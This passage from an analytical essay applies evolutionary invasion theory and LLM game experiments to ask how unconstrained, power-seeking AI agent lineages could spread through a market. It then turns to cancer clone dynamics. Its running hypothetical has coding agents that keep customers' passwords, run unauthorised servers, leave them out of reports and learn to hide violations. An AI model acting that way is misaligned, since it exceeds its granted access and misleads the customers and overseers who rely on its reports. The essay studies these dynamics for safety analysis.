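In a population of 10, the disadvantaged type does almost as well as the neutral one, because chance outweighs small differences in fitness. The relevant population size is the number of independent decisions, which may be far smaller than the number of copies. If a dozen purchasing managers choose the agents for 50,000 jobs, each choice affects thousands of copies at once. A disadvantaged lineage could win such a market because a few managers happened to pick it.

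Establishment doesn't always lead to takeover. *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* (2018) distinguishes a single invader that is fitter than the residents from one whose probability of takeover exceeds 1/*N*. In the market where the invader's advantage shrinks with its share, a single copy becomes established about 4 percent of the time. Its lineage then grows to about half the market and, in a large population, would stay near that level for a very long time.

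### Crossing a threshold by luck

A lineage with a threshold share is at a disadvantage until it reaches that share, so it needs luck to get there. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) found in *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations* that, if selection is weak and the population is large, the invader's probability of takeover exceeds 1/*N* when the threshold is below one third. Since 1/*N* is the probability for a neutral type, "chance favours takeover" here means that the invader does better than a neutral type would, though it may still fail nearly every time.

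In *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007) express the condition in terms of fitness at a single frequency. The invader must be fitter than the resident when it makes up one third of the population, so *S*(1/3) must be positive in the notation used here.

The one-third figure comes from how often a new lineage visits each share of the population. When a lineage starts from one copy and its share changes mainly by luck, it visits low shares more often than high ones. The expected number of visits to a share *x* is proportional to 1 − *x*, so the invader's advantage at each share has that weight in the average. The average share under these weights is one third, and because *S*(*x*) is a straight line, the average advantage is *S*(1/3).

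In the market where power yields more power, *S*(*x*) is −0.02 + 0.10*x* and the threshold is 20 percent. *S*(1/3) is about 0.013, so the rule predicts that a single unconstrained copy is more likely to take over than a neutral type. With 100 agents, and each agent's fitness set at 1 plus its average payoff, the probabilities are about 1.4 percent for the unconstrained copy and 1 percent for a neutral type. If the early disadvantage were 0.04 instead of 0.02, the threshold would be 40 percent and *S*(1/3) would be negative, so the rule would no longer predict this advantage.

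The condition of weak selection matters in large populations. With the same payoffs and 1,000 agents, the probability of takeover is about 0.07 percent, below the 0.1 percent expected for a neutral lineage. With 10,000 agents, it is less than one in ten billion. The threshold is 20 percent in every case, but with 10,000 agents the lineage has to grow to 2,000 copies against steady selection, which almost never happens by chance.

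Sample and Allen trace the problem to the order of two limits. The one-third rule follows if selection becomes weak first and the population then becomes large. In the reverse order, the probability of takeover goes to zero for any invader that is at a disadvantage when rare, whatever its threshold. For a market with many thousands of agents and growth differences of a few percent, the reverse order is usually the better guide, and a low threshold then gives a lone copy almost no help.

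The rule also depends on the details of reproduction. Wu (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, identifies models that violate it, and *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that no similar rule may hold when the population size fluctuates. Both findings are reasons to distrust the rule in a young market that grows in bursts.

Restraint can benefit from the same kind of luck. Nowak and colleagues analysed how a single "tit-for-tat" player could spread among players who always defect. Tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies its partner's previous move. With the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), its threshold is one third when pairs play three rounds on average and about 6 percent when they play ten. In a large population under weak selection, chance therefore favours tit-for-tat when pairs play more than three rounds on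 average.

Very small populations are less favourable to cooperation, because a cooperator in so small a group helps a large share of its competitors. More than 6.75 rounds are required in a population of four, and more than 10.5 in a population of three. In the coding market, a restrained product line with only two rivals would face a similar disadvantage from helping them.

### A steady supply of new variants

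A type that loses ground can still be present all the time if restrained lineages keep producing it. Retraining may weaken a constraint, a customer may edit it out, or an error may drop it. Suppose that a market has about 10,000 agents, that 10 of them become unconstrained in each period, and that 90 percent of the unconstrained agents already present remain. Their number changes according to

next number = 0.9 × current number + 10

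The number of power-seeking AIs settles at 100, where 10 leave and 10 arrive each period. Starting from none, it reaches about 65 after 10 periods. If arrivals stopped at 100, fewer than one would remain after 44 periods, because the type cannot sustain itself.

Mathematicians call this a branching process with immigration. Each member leaves a random number of successors, averaging *m*, and an average of *I* newcomers arrive in each period. If *m* is below 1, the long-run average number of members is *I*/(1 − *m*). If each unconstrained agent survives a period with probability 0.9 and arrivals are Poisson with an average of 10 per period, the population averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and usually stays between 80 and 120. If each agent instead leaves two copies 45 percent of the time and none otherwise, the average is still 100, but the standard deviation rises to about 24.

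The number of unconstrained agents is therefore a poor measure of danger. Raising *m* from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the average number from 100 to 1,000, but the type still depends entirely on new arrivals. At *m* = 1.01, with the same 10 arrivals per period, the type can grow without them. Early counts would look much alike at 0.99 and 1.01, so an observer would have to trace which unconstrained agents descend from earlier ones and which have just lost a constraint.

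Population geneticists call the same situation mutation-selection balance. Harmful mutations remain in a population because new ones appear as fast as selection removes the old. For organisms with one copy of each gene, the harmful type's share is roughly *u*/*s*, where *u* is the rate at which normal members turn into it and *s* is its disadvantage. In the example, *u* is 0.001 and *s* is 0.1, which gives a share of 1 percent, or 100 of the 10,000 agents.

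The supply becomes more dangerous when there is a threshold. Let a fraction *u* of restrained agents become unconstrained in each period. The equation for the unconstrained share is then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)*S*(*x*) + *u*(1 − *x*)

In the market with the 20 percent threshold, arrivals balance losses when *u* equals 0.02*x* − 0.10*x*². At *u* = 0.0005, the unconstrained share settles at about 3 percent, and the threshold falls from 20 to 17 percent. At *u* = 0.001, the settling level and the threshold meet at 10 percent. If more than one in a thousand restrained agents become unconstrained each period, the share can no longer settle at a low level, and the unconstrained type eventually takes over even without luck. Just above that rate, its share stays near 10 percent for hundreds of periods, which an observer could mistake for a stable balance.

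Repeated origins also matter for types that have an advantage from the start. Suppose one restrained agent in 10,000 becomes unconstrained each generation and gains a 5 percent advantage. In a population of 100, the first successful lineage appears after about 2,100 generations on average. In a population of 10,000, it appears after about 21, because a hundred times as many agents could become unconstrained. The wait is longer if a lineage must lose several constraints before it gains any advantage, just as a cell lineage usually needs several changes to become a cancer.

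### Copies that share a fate

Copies of one AI model don't succeed or fail independently, because they tend to make the same mistakes and their developer can withdraw them all at once. *Convergent Evolution During Local Adaptation to Patchy Landscapes* treats copies of a new mutant gene as approximately independent while they are rare, which lets biologists multiply the copies' chances of failure. In the population of 100, fourteen independent origins have an even chance of producing a takeover. If the same events decide the fate of all fourteen, the chance remains 4.8 percent, the same as for a single origin.

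Indirect evidence suggests that copies of a model behave alike. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemma games with five commercial models, pairing each model with itself. They varied the size of the payoffs, the language and the instructions about personality. Most of the variation in cooperation came from differences between the models and differences in how they responded to payoff size. Ten-round games are weak evidence about survival in a market, but the result suggests that a hundred copies of one model give much less independent information than a hundred separate models would.

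Risks shared by all copies limit a lineage's chance of success, however many copies there are. If there is a 30 percent chance that a developer discovers the password habit and recalls every copy, the lineage's chance of success can't exceed 70 percent, even with a million copies in service.

Launching enough copies at once, though, removes most of the risk Haldane calculated of a lineage dying out through ordinary bad luck. A mutation usually begins in one cell or organism, whereas a developer can put thousands of copies of a new model into service on the day of release. In a large market, a lineage with a 5 percent advantage has about a 39 percent chance of taking over from 10 copies and about a 95 percent chance from 60. From 1,000 copies, the chance of failure through independent bad luck is negligible. Even with an advantage of 0.1 percent, where a single copy has about one chance in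 a thousand of taking over, 5,000 copies have a 99 percent chance.

Releasing more copies at once raises the chance of takeover most where there is a threshold. In the market of 10,000 agents with a threshold of 20 percent, a single copy had less than one chance in ten billion of taking over, while 1,500 copies would have about a 7 percent chance and 2,500 about a 93 percent chance. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) ran Moran processes on 12 agents with strategies written by language models, and aggressive agents took over more often when they began with eight places instead of four.

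A large release can also delay the extinction of a lineage that is at a disadvantage. If 2,500 copies lose 5 percent of their number in each generation, about 150 generations pass before one copy is left. During that time, an update could remove the disadvantage, or customers' preferences could change in the lineage's favour. A mutant that starts as a single copy with the same disadvantage would usually be gone within a few generations.

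A defect in a shared base model can bypass the process. Suppose the six coding lines have equal market shares and four of them use the same base model. An update to that model weakens the habit of returning passwords, and within a week agents from all four lines are keeping them. Two thirds of the market is now unconstrained, but no lineage has outgrown another. The behaviour has spread by converting existing lineages, so neither establishment probabilities nor one lineage's growth rate would have predicted it. Whether it persists depends on *S*(*x*) at the new share, and two thirds is far above a threshold of 20 percent.

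The three cases also call for different responses. If one lineage is invading, its developer can withdraw the product, or customers can stop buying it. If the base model has a defect, withdrawing one of the four products leaves the other three hoarding passwords, but correcting the base model could restore the constraint in all four. If the four lines lost the constraint separately, correcting one would not help the others, and the developers would have to change whatever in their training keeps producing the habit. The lineage records that Rana and Singh propose would help distinguish these cases, provided the records identify the base model and the date of each update.

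## What a lineage gains or loses by dropping constraints

The worked examples so far assumed that an unconstrained lineage had an advantage of 5 percent or a disadvantage of 2 percent, because those figures kept the arithmetic easy. For a real lineage, only evidence can establish the sign and size of the advantage. The sign determines whether a rare lineage can grow, and the size determines how quickly it grows and how often a single copy becomes established. A well-known argument holds that the sign is positive. Most of the language model experiments described below suggest that it is negative, but those experiments used games whose rules reward restraint.

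### Why competition might reward fewer constraints

Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information, often at others' expense. He reasons that natural selection tends to favour such behaviour, and that it may come to dominate AI development because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise determine which systems survive. He thinks one careful developer can't prevent this, since others will build less altruistic agents that outcompete its own. He allows that unprecedented coordination among companies and countries could stop the process by ending the competition.

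Competition can favor agents with weak constraints because constraints remove options. An agent whose only constraint is to avoid getting caught can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also gain from violations that would go unnoticed.

Hendrycks expects several other traits to help an AI system spread. Power-seeking helps because an agent with more resources does its customer's work better, so the customer uses it more. An agent that is hard to switch off lasts longer. An agent that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful, and training can encourage false appearances because people reward answers they believe to be right. The sixth line of coding agents could have all three traits. Its spare passwords speed up jobs, its extra servers become part of customers' nightly software builds, and its reports don't mention those servers.

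His evidence that competition already erodes safety comes from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. At each step developers gained performance and lost some understanding of their systems. This shows that they will give up a safety-related property when keeping it would reduce performance. The history is weaker evidence about constraints, because deep learning spread for its results and opacity was a side effect. A habit of hoarding servers would spread in the same way only if it brought some gain itself or arose from the same training that improves results.

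The argument from options also assumes that an unused option costs nothing and that the agent uses it only when it pays. We can write the average gain per job as

*p*[(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*] − *T*

Here *p* is the share of jobs that offer an opening, and *q* is the chance that the customer discovers the violation. *G* is the gain if the customer doesn't discover it, and *L* is the loss if the customer does. *T* is the business the lineage loses on every job because customers suspect it of having weaker limits.

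Suppose that an ordinary job earns a profit of 1, hoarding adds another 1 when it works, and discovery loses the lineage the next 30 jobs from that customer. Hoarding then pays only if the chance of discovery, *q*, is below 1 in 31, or about 3 percent. If *q* is 1 percent and one job in fifty offers an opportunity to hoard, the gain averages 0.014 per job. A discount equal to 1.4 percent of the profit on each job, offered to reassure suspicious customers, would cancel that gain.

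Hendrycks's conclusion therefore needs evidence, missing from his history of AI, on how often openings arise, how well agents recognise them, and how customers treat a lineage they suspect.

### How restraint can pay

Restraint can gain a lineage resources as well as lose them. A bank may give an agent access to its payment systems only if the agent reliably gives that access back. The restrained lines then earn by legitimate work what the sixth line could get only by stealing. The law may also bar some customers from buying from a lineage with a record of break-ins. If 40 percent of demand comes from buyers who require a clean audit, a lineage that fails the audit must win two thirds more business from each remaining buyer to make up for the lost sales.

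Customers can also leave a product that is hard to avoid. Web browsers are one of Hendrycks's examples of evolution outside biology. Some websites required Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft prevented users from removing it, but people still abandoned it as it gained a reputation for being slow, unstable and insecure. Microsoft retired it in 2022. Making a product hard to remove may delay customers' departure without preventing it.

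Repeated dealings can make restraint pay even without audits or laws. Take the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and suppose that residents cooperate until their partner defects and defect from then on. A defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which averages 1 + 4/*n* over *n* rounds. Cooperators average 3 with each other, so a rare defector's advantage is

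*c* − *a* = 4/*n* − 2

This is +2 for a single round, zero for two rounds and −1.6 for ten. Defection pays only when partners meet once.

All these benefits of restraint depend on somebody noticing violations. A customer who never learns about the extra servers has no reason to leave. The chance of discovery, *q*, can also fall over time, because hoarding lineages that hide their servers better keep more customers. So a lineage that looks uncompetitive when most of its violations are discovered could have a descendant that gains share mainly by hiding them.

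### Strategies written by language models

Willis and colleagues (2025) asked language models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, converted each strategy into a program, and had the programs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They then used the scores as fitness in a Moran process, an evolutionary simulation. With ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, aggressive agents took over in 4 to 19 percent of runs that began with equal numbers of each type, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance.

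In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the design with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude under each of three prompts. One described the game directly, one disguised it as a real-world problem such as a trade negotiation, and one had the model criticise and rewrite its first answer. The 75 strategies from each model and prompt played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. The Moran process had 12 agents, and each condition had 500 runs.

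When aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents started in equal numbers, aggressive agents took over in 2 to 27 percent of runs. Cooperative agents won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents in the other two. Even when 8 of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start, they took over in only 12 to 65 percent of runs, compared with the 67 percent expected by chance.

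One weakness was that each company's model also coded its own strategies, so a difference between models could reflect programming skill. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026) removed this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini code every strategy from DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. Aggressive agents took over in 1 to 23 percent of runs from an equal start. Under the direct prompt, the figures were 1 percent for Qwen, 2 for Kimi, 8 for GLM and 9 for DeepSeek. Their average was 5 percent, the same as for the four Western models, so the differences within each group were larger than the difference between the groups' averages.

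Cooperative agents won most often in only 6 of the 12 Chinese-model combinations, and neutral agents won most often in the other 6. This difference from the Western models isn't reliable, because the number of combinations where cooperative agents won most often rose from 6 to 9 when Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 convert a tenth of the strategies again. Under the direct prompt, aggressive agents' share of wins changed by at most 4 percentage points.

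Both studies list the average payoffs for each pairing, so we can use those payoffs in the invasion test. Cooperative agents stand in for the restrained residents and aggressive agents for the unconstrained lineage. The table shows the payoffs, in points per round, for five of the 24 combinations.

| Model and prompt | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Advantage when rare, *c* − *a* | Advantage when nearly universal, *d* − *b* |
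|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, direct | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 2.98 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.00 | −1.09 | −0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewritten | 3.00 | 2.77 | 2.82 | 2.43 | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, disguised | 2.57 | 0.99 | 1.80 | 1.29 | −0.78 | +0.30 |
| GLM-5.1, disguised | 3.00 | 1.17 | 2.12 | 1.54 | −0.88 | +0.37 |

A rare aggressive agent does worse than the residents in all 24 combinations, but in 7 of them aggression has an advantage when nearly all agents are aggressive. In those 7, the advantage begins once the share of aggressive agents passes a threshold. The lowest thresholds are about 71 percent for GLM-5.1 and 72 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with the disguised prompt. When runs began close to those thresholds, with 67 percent aggressive agents, the aggressive agents took over in 70 percent of runs for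 GLM-5.1 and 65 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, about as often as chance alone would produce.

The Qwen3-Max row also shows that the sign of the difference depends on the match length, which the experimenters chose. The aggressive strategies never cooperated, and the cooperative ones stopped cooperating with them after the first round. The formula 4/*n* − 2 gives −1.996 for 1,000 rounds, which is exactly the measured difference before rounding. With the same strategies and a single round, the difference would be +2.

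Averaged over the eight models, the disadvantage of a rare aggressive agent fell from 1.32 points under the direct prompt to 0.63 after the model had criticised and revised its strategies. Part of this drop occurred because the aggressive strategies became more like the cooperative ones. The gap between their rates of cooperation narrowed for every model, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it fell from 56 percentage points to 16. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that self-criticism may help more capable models write better aggressive strategies, but the drop alone does not show that it did.

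Mistakes helped aggressive agents. When each move had a 10 percent chance of flipping, they took over more often from an equal start in all 24 combinations. From an aggressive majority, they took over in 52 to 77 percent of runs with the Western models and 55 to 80 percent with the Chinese ones. Two tit-for-tat players, for example, keep punishing each other for accidents, so over a long match they average 2.25 points a round instead of 3. A player who always tries to defect against tit-for-tat gets about 1.6 points, because some of its own errors and its partner's produce cooperation. Errors therefore shrink the defector's disadvantage from 2 points to about 0.65. In a market of coding agents, a server left running by a network fault could have the same effect as such an error if customers mistook it for hoarding.

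These experiments test whether strategies that a model wrote on request can invade one another. Each population contained strategies from only one model, so the experiments don't show how Gemini agents would do among Claude agents. The populations were also tiny. Zúñiga Bolívar cites later work by Willis and colleagues with hundreds of agents that copied one another's strategies. In that work, newer models led to worse outcomes for the group. No one yet knows whether the number of agents or the method of copying explains the conflicting results.

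### Agents that read each other's programs

In the experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, each agent could inspect its opponent's previous program before writing its own. All the agents were copies of Kimi-K2 and differed only in their prompts. One type was told to maximise its payoff, the second to do so while avoiding deception and exploitation, and the third to deceive whenever that helped. Each pairing had ten independent runs. In each run the agents wrote ten successive programs, and each program played ten rounds.

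The researchers put the average payoffs into replicator dynamics, a model in which types that earn more than the population average become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, meaning that a few members of the other type could not invade.

The result was different in the second game, the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour but loses 2 when the opponent takes one. Whatever the starting mixture, the plain payoff maximisers completely replaced both other types.

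This is the clearest case in these experiments of a type spreading because it has one fewer constraint. The winning prompt lacked the cooperators' instruction to avoid deceiving or exploiting others, but it didn't tell agents to deceive. Agents explicitly told to deceive lost, so dropping the constraint worked better here than deliberately adopting the behaviour it ruled out.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to program, whereas the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and time. If so, restraint held up better in the game where retaliation was simpler. Tit-for-tat and its variants also appear often in the text that models learn from, which may have helped the cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. Each pairing was run only ten times, and a modest error in the average payoffs could move the boundary between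 the two stable populations.

### Raising the stakes

A lineage might keep its constraints while violations are worth little and abandon them as the stakes rise. In the equations for *S*(*x*), multiplying every payoff by ten makes the population change ten times as fast but doesn't change the sign of *S*(*x*) or the threshold. In a finite population, higher stakes reduce the role of luck, so the type that selection favours wins more often.

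Han and colleagues compared this theory with the behaviour of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20. They multiplied the payoffs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. The incentives stayed the same, so an agent that only maximised its payoffs should not have changed its play, but all five models changed theirs. Claude's cooperation rate varied by 8 percentage points across the factors, and Grok's ranged from 27 to 91 percent.

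For the evolutionary comparison, the researchers simulated 100 agents that each followed one of four standard strategies and imitated higher earners. As payoffs rose, agents that always defect took a growing share of the population. Their long-run share was higher at the largest payoffs than at the smallest in all 80 versions of the simulation. In the pooled data from the language models, always defecting became less common as payoffs rose. When payoffs were at least a quarter of the original, agents that always defect made up 45 to 100 percent of the simulated population, but only 26 to 31 percent of the language models' games most resembled that strategy.

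The simulation replaced poor earners, whereas the experiment kept the same five models at every payoff level, so no selection acted on them. The gap between the two results is therefore not evidence that language models resist the incentive to defect. A market that replaced poor earners with copies of better ones could still end up full of defectors. The pooled trend also came mainly from the GPT and Grok models, while the others showed different trends.

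The same study shows that changing a line of text can shift behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended, which is a problem for any experiment that creates lineages this way. Han and colleagues told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. At the two smallest payoff levels, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. Qwen and Grok did so at every level, and for Qwen the difference averaged 68 percentage points at the larger payoffs. A developer who loosened an instruction could likewise misjudge which way behaviour would change.

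### When one defector harms the whole group

An agent can gain on its immediate rivals while making everyone, including itself, poorer. Whether its lineage spreads then depends on how many agents it competes with outside that group. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied this with a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and may put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses a target of 120 units (an equal share is 20 per player), a catastrophe may destroy everyone's savings.

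The researchers ran 3,950 games with Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Of these games, 1,500 included two different models, so the study is a better guide to competition between lineages than the experiments in which each model played only with copies of itself.

Gemini almost always paid exactly 2 units per round. Qwen usually paid the same for nine rounds and nothing in the last. In the sample, tables with six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but when one copy of Qwen replaced one of Gemini, only 11 of 30 tables reached it.

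Suppose that missing the target brings a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, in which players lose all their remaining units. If Qwen skips its last contribution and its group falls 2 units short, Qwen has 22 units left and expects to keep 2.2. The five Gemini players have 20 each and expect to keep 2. Missing the target hurts everyone in the group, but it leaves Qwen slightly ahead of the others, which is enough for Qwen to spread in a population of just six agents. In a larger population, Qwen also competes with Gemini players in successful groups, who keep all 20 units.

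Huynh and colleagues simulated the spread of the five models using payoffs from the actual games. With six agents in the population, selection favoured Qwen, and at a 90 percent risk of catastrophe 47 percent of tables reached the target, compared with 76 percent when the models were chosen at random. With 30 agents, selection favoured Gemini at risks of 50 and 90 percent. The switch from Qwen to Gemini came at only seven or eight agents. At a 10 percent risk, Qwen won in populations of both sizes.

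Gemini's failure in the smallest population fits the theory of Nowak and colleagues, in which cooperators do poorly in very small populations. The results are fragile, though, because the winner changed under weak selection and when one of the candidate models was removed.

The study also shows that one sentence in the prompt can remove restraint. At zero risk of catastrophe, a contribution benefits nobody, yet with a neutrally worded prompt Claude paid 18.0 units on average and Gemini 19.9. Adding an opening sentence that told each agent to care only about its own final cash payoff cut the averages to 0.3 and 1.4. At a 10 percent risk, though, both models kept paying about 20 units despite that sentence.

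Competition in these games changed how common each model or strategy was, but not the models' weights. Huynh and colleagues cite a study that went a step further, in which Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) let the prompts of language-model agents evolve. The prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individual agents and stayed cooperative when it acted on groups. Prompts are among the things an AI lineage inherits, so this is closer to evolution within a lineage, but it is little evidence of how easily selection would change the weights.

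### From game scores to a growth rate

To use any of these results as *s*, we need to convert points into growth. If one point per round adds *w* to a lineage's monthly growth rate, then

*s* = *w*(*c* − *a*)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the direct prompt, *c* − *a* is −1.09. The aggressive lineage therefore grows more slowly than the residents, by 1.1 percentage points a month if *w* is 0.01 and by 10.9 if *w* is 0.1. None of the experiments measured *w*, so there is no evidence that either figure is right.

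If the number of successors is proportional to points, a rare aggressive agent leaves 6 percent fewer successors than a resident in the mildest of the 24 combinations and 67 percent fewer in the harshest. That range is already wide, and the proportional rule is only a convenient assumption, since customers don't buy copies of a coding agent in proportion to the points it earns in negotiations.

The sign of the effect doesn't automatically carry over to other settings either. Dropping constraints hurt in long matches between agents that could recognise and punish defection. It helped the plain payoff maximisers in the Coin Game, and it would help in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. A software market includes one-off purchases as well as long contracts, and some violations in it stay hidden, so a single negative result from a 1,000-round game can't represent the whole market.

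These games are also a poor test of power-seeking in particular, because the points a defector earns in the prisoner's dilemma don't make it any stronger in its next match. By contrast, an agent that keeps a password can use it next month to get another one. Hendrycks's argument relies on this kind of accumulation, which the experiments leave out. Their negative results are therefore evidence against the claim that selfish strategies generally win, but only weak evidence about a lineage whose gains make later gains easier.

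A direct estimate would require data from deployed agents. A developer could randomly assign customers to two versions of an agent that differ in one constraint, and record renewals, revoked access, running copies and hours of server use for each. Suppose each deployment of the restrained version leads to an average of one new deployment, each deployment of the other version leads to an average of 1.05, and both numbers follow Poisson distributions. The developer would then need about 6,400 independent deployments of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. Copies that serve the same customer aren't independent, since one decision can end them all.

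A small trial can mislead in a market with a threshold, so the developer would have to repeat the trial in separate groups of customers with larger shares of unconstrained agents. This would expose more customers to the behaviour being tested.

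## How a cancer cell lineage spreads in the body

In a cancer, descendants of one of the body's own cells invade a tissue whose residents are normal cells. The invaders form a clone, which is all the cells that descend from one cell and inherit its changes. Biologists can read the mutations in these clones and estimate how fast they grow, so they can compare invasion theory with real populations.

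The lineage of an ordinary body cell, such as a skin cell, ends when the animal dies, because only eggs and sperm carry genes into the next generation. Ducasse, Arnal and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer*, describe body cells as giving up reproduction to pass on the genes they share with the rest of the body. This fits Hamilton's rule, because cells descended from one fertilised egg have a relatedness close to 1.

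If a mutation makes a cell divide more often than its neighbours, the cell's descendants take up more of the tissue, even if they eventually kill the body and die with it. Aktipis (2015) points out in *Principles of cooperation across systems* that selection acts on cells and on whole animals at the same time. Animals that suppress cancer leave more offspring, but selection favours suppression only as strong and as lasting as the animal needs to reproduce.

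### Five kinds of cooperation between cells

In *Cancer across the tree of life*, Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) list five kinds of cooperation that a multicellular body needs. They define cheating as breaking the body's shared rules in a way that gives the cell a fitness advantage, and note that the word doesn't imply an evolved strategy.

The first kind is restraint in dividing. In most tissues, only stem cells and their immediate descendants divide, and several checks stop other cells from dividing. A cell that escapes these checks leaves more descendants, which is the most direct way for a cheat to gain.

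The second is programmed cell death, the process by which infected, malformed or surplus cells normally destroy themselves. A cell that no longer responds to the signals that trigger this process stays alive and may go on dividing. A clone's growth rate is its rate of division minus its rate of death, so lowering the death rate speeds its growth as much as raising the division rate by the same amount.

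Cells also share the body's work by specialising, and many specialised cells can no longer divide. A cell that stays unspecialised can keep dividing while doing none of the tissue's work. Pathologists grade the severity of a tumour partly by how specialised its cells still are.

The fourth kind is sharing resources. Cells deep inside a large body depend on blood vessels for oxygen and nutrients. Tumour cells can release signals that make new vessels grow towards them, and they often use nutrients less efficiently than normal cells do.

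Finally, cells maintain their surroundings, including the extracellular matrix, a network of proteins that supports them. Cancer cells break down this matrix with enzymes and the by-products of their altered metabolism, which opens a path into neighbouring tissue.

Aktipis and colleagues call cheating on division and death "demographic", and cheating on labour, resources and surroundings "economic". They found signs of both in every cancer or cancer-like growth they reviewed, including growths in corals, cacti and fungi. Extra divisions benefit only the clone that makes them, but a new blood vessel also feeds neighbouring cells that did not signal for it.

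### From one cell to a spreading tumour

Cancer begins when one cell acquires a change that its descendants inherit, usually a mutation. Most mutations, called passengers, don't affect growth, but a driver mutation gives the cell a growth advantage. If the first carrier's descendants don't die out by chance while they are few, they expand into a clone. Any cell in that clone may then acquire a second driver and start a faster-growing clone within the first.

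After several rounds of this, some cells may break through the membrane that separates their tissue from the next. Aktipis and colleagues count a growth as a cancer once it has done this or spread to a distant part of the body. Surgeons can often cure a patient by removing a tumour before either happens. Later, cells that travel through the blood can start new tumours, called metastases, in other organs.

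### Why cancer rates rise so steeply with age

Long before anyone could sequence a tumour, death records suggested that cancer needs several changes. *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis* (Armitage and Doll, 1954) examined deaths from 17 types of cancer in England and Wales in 1950 and 1951. For cancers of the stomach, colon, rectum and pancreas, the death rate between the ages of 25 and 74 rose with roughly the sixth power of age. Doubling a person's age from 35 to 70 would multiply the death rate by about 2⁶, or 64.

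Suppose that a cell becomes cancerous after *k* changes in a fixed order, and that change *i* has a small, constant probability *p*ᵢ of occurring each year. By age *t*, the chance that a cell has undergone the first *k* − 1 changes in any order is about *p*₁*t* × *p*₂*t* × … × *p*ₖ₋₁*t*. Only one of the (*k* − 1)! possible orders is the right one. The last change must then occur in the current year, with probability *p*ₖ. If *N* cells are at risk, the number of new cancers per person per year is about

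*N* *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₖ *t*ᵏ⁻¹/(*k* − 1)!

A sixth power therefore corresponds to seven changes. The powers that Armitage and Doll fitted to these cancers and to cancer of the oesophagus in men ranged from 4.97 to 6.48, which suggests six or seven changes.

The same reasoning predicts when an exposure does the most harm. A substance that causes the first change is most dangerous early in life, because the altered cells then have decades to acquire the others. A substance that causes the last change affects only the current rate of new cancers. Cancers of the lung, breast and prostate did not follow the sixth-power rule, which Armitage and Doll attributed to changes in smoking habits over the years and in hormone levels during life.

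They didn't regard the number seven as proven. Coronary thrombosis and gastric ulcer also rise steeply with age, and it seemed unlikely that all these diseases had the same mechanism. Ashley (1969), in *The two "hit" and multiple "hit" theories of carcinogenesis*, notes that in 1957 Armitage and Doll published an alternative that explained the death rates with only two changes.

With clonal expansion, fewer changes could produce the same curve. In a flat tissue, a clone whose edge advances at a steady speed covers an area proportional to the square of its age. Three changes without expansion would make the cancer rate rise with the second power of age. Expansion after the first change adds two powers, and expansion after the second adds two more, giving a sixth power again. *Dynamic changes of driver genes’ mutations across clinical stages* cites an estimate that three driver mutations are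 enough for lung and colorectal cancer. We can't tell from age curves alone whether those cancers need three changes with expansion or seven without it.

### How large the growth advantage is

Bozic, Antal and colleagues (2010), in *Accumulation of driver and passenger mutations during tumor progression*, estimated the advantage of a typical driver mutation by using passenger mutations as a clock. In the genes they considered, a cell line gains about 0.016 passengers per division, however fast its clone is growing. A slower-growing clone takes longer to produce its next driver, so it collects more passengers. In their model, a driver with a 0.4 percent advantage leads to about 22 passengers between the first and second drivers, and one with a 0.8 percent advantage leads to about 12.

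Fitting the model to 14 brain tumours and 9 pancreatic tumours gave best estimates of 0.40 percent and 0.41 percent extra growth per driver mutation in each cell generation. The agreement is encouraging, although both estimates assume the same mutation rates. The brain tumour estimate rose to 0.65 percent with an assumed driver mutation rate of one in a million, and fell to 0.32 percent with a rate of one in ten thousand.

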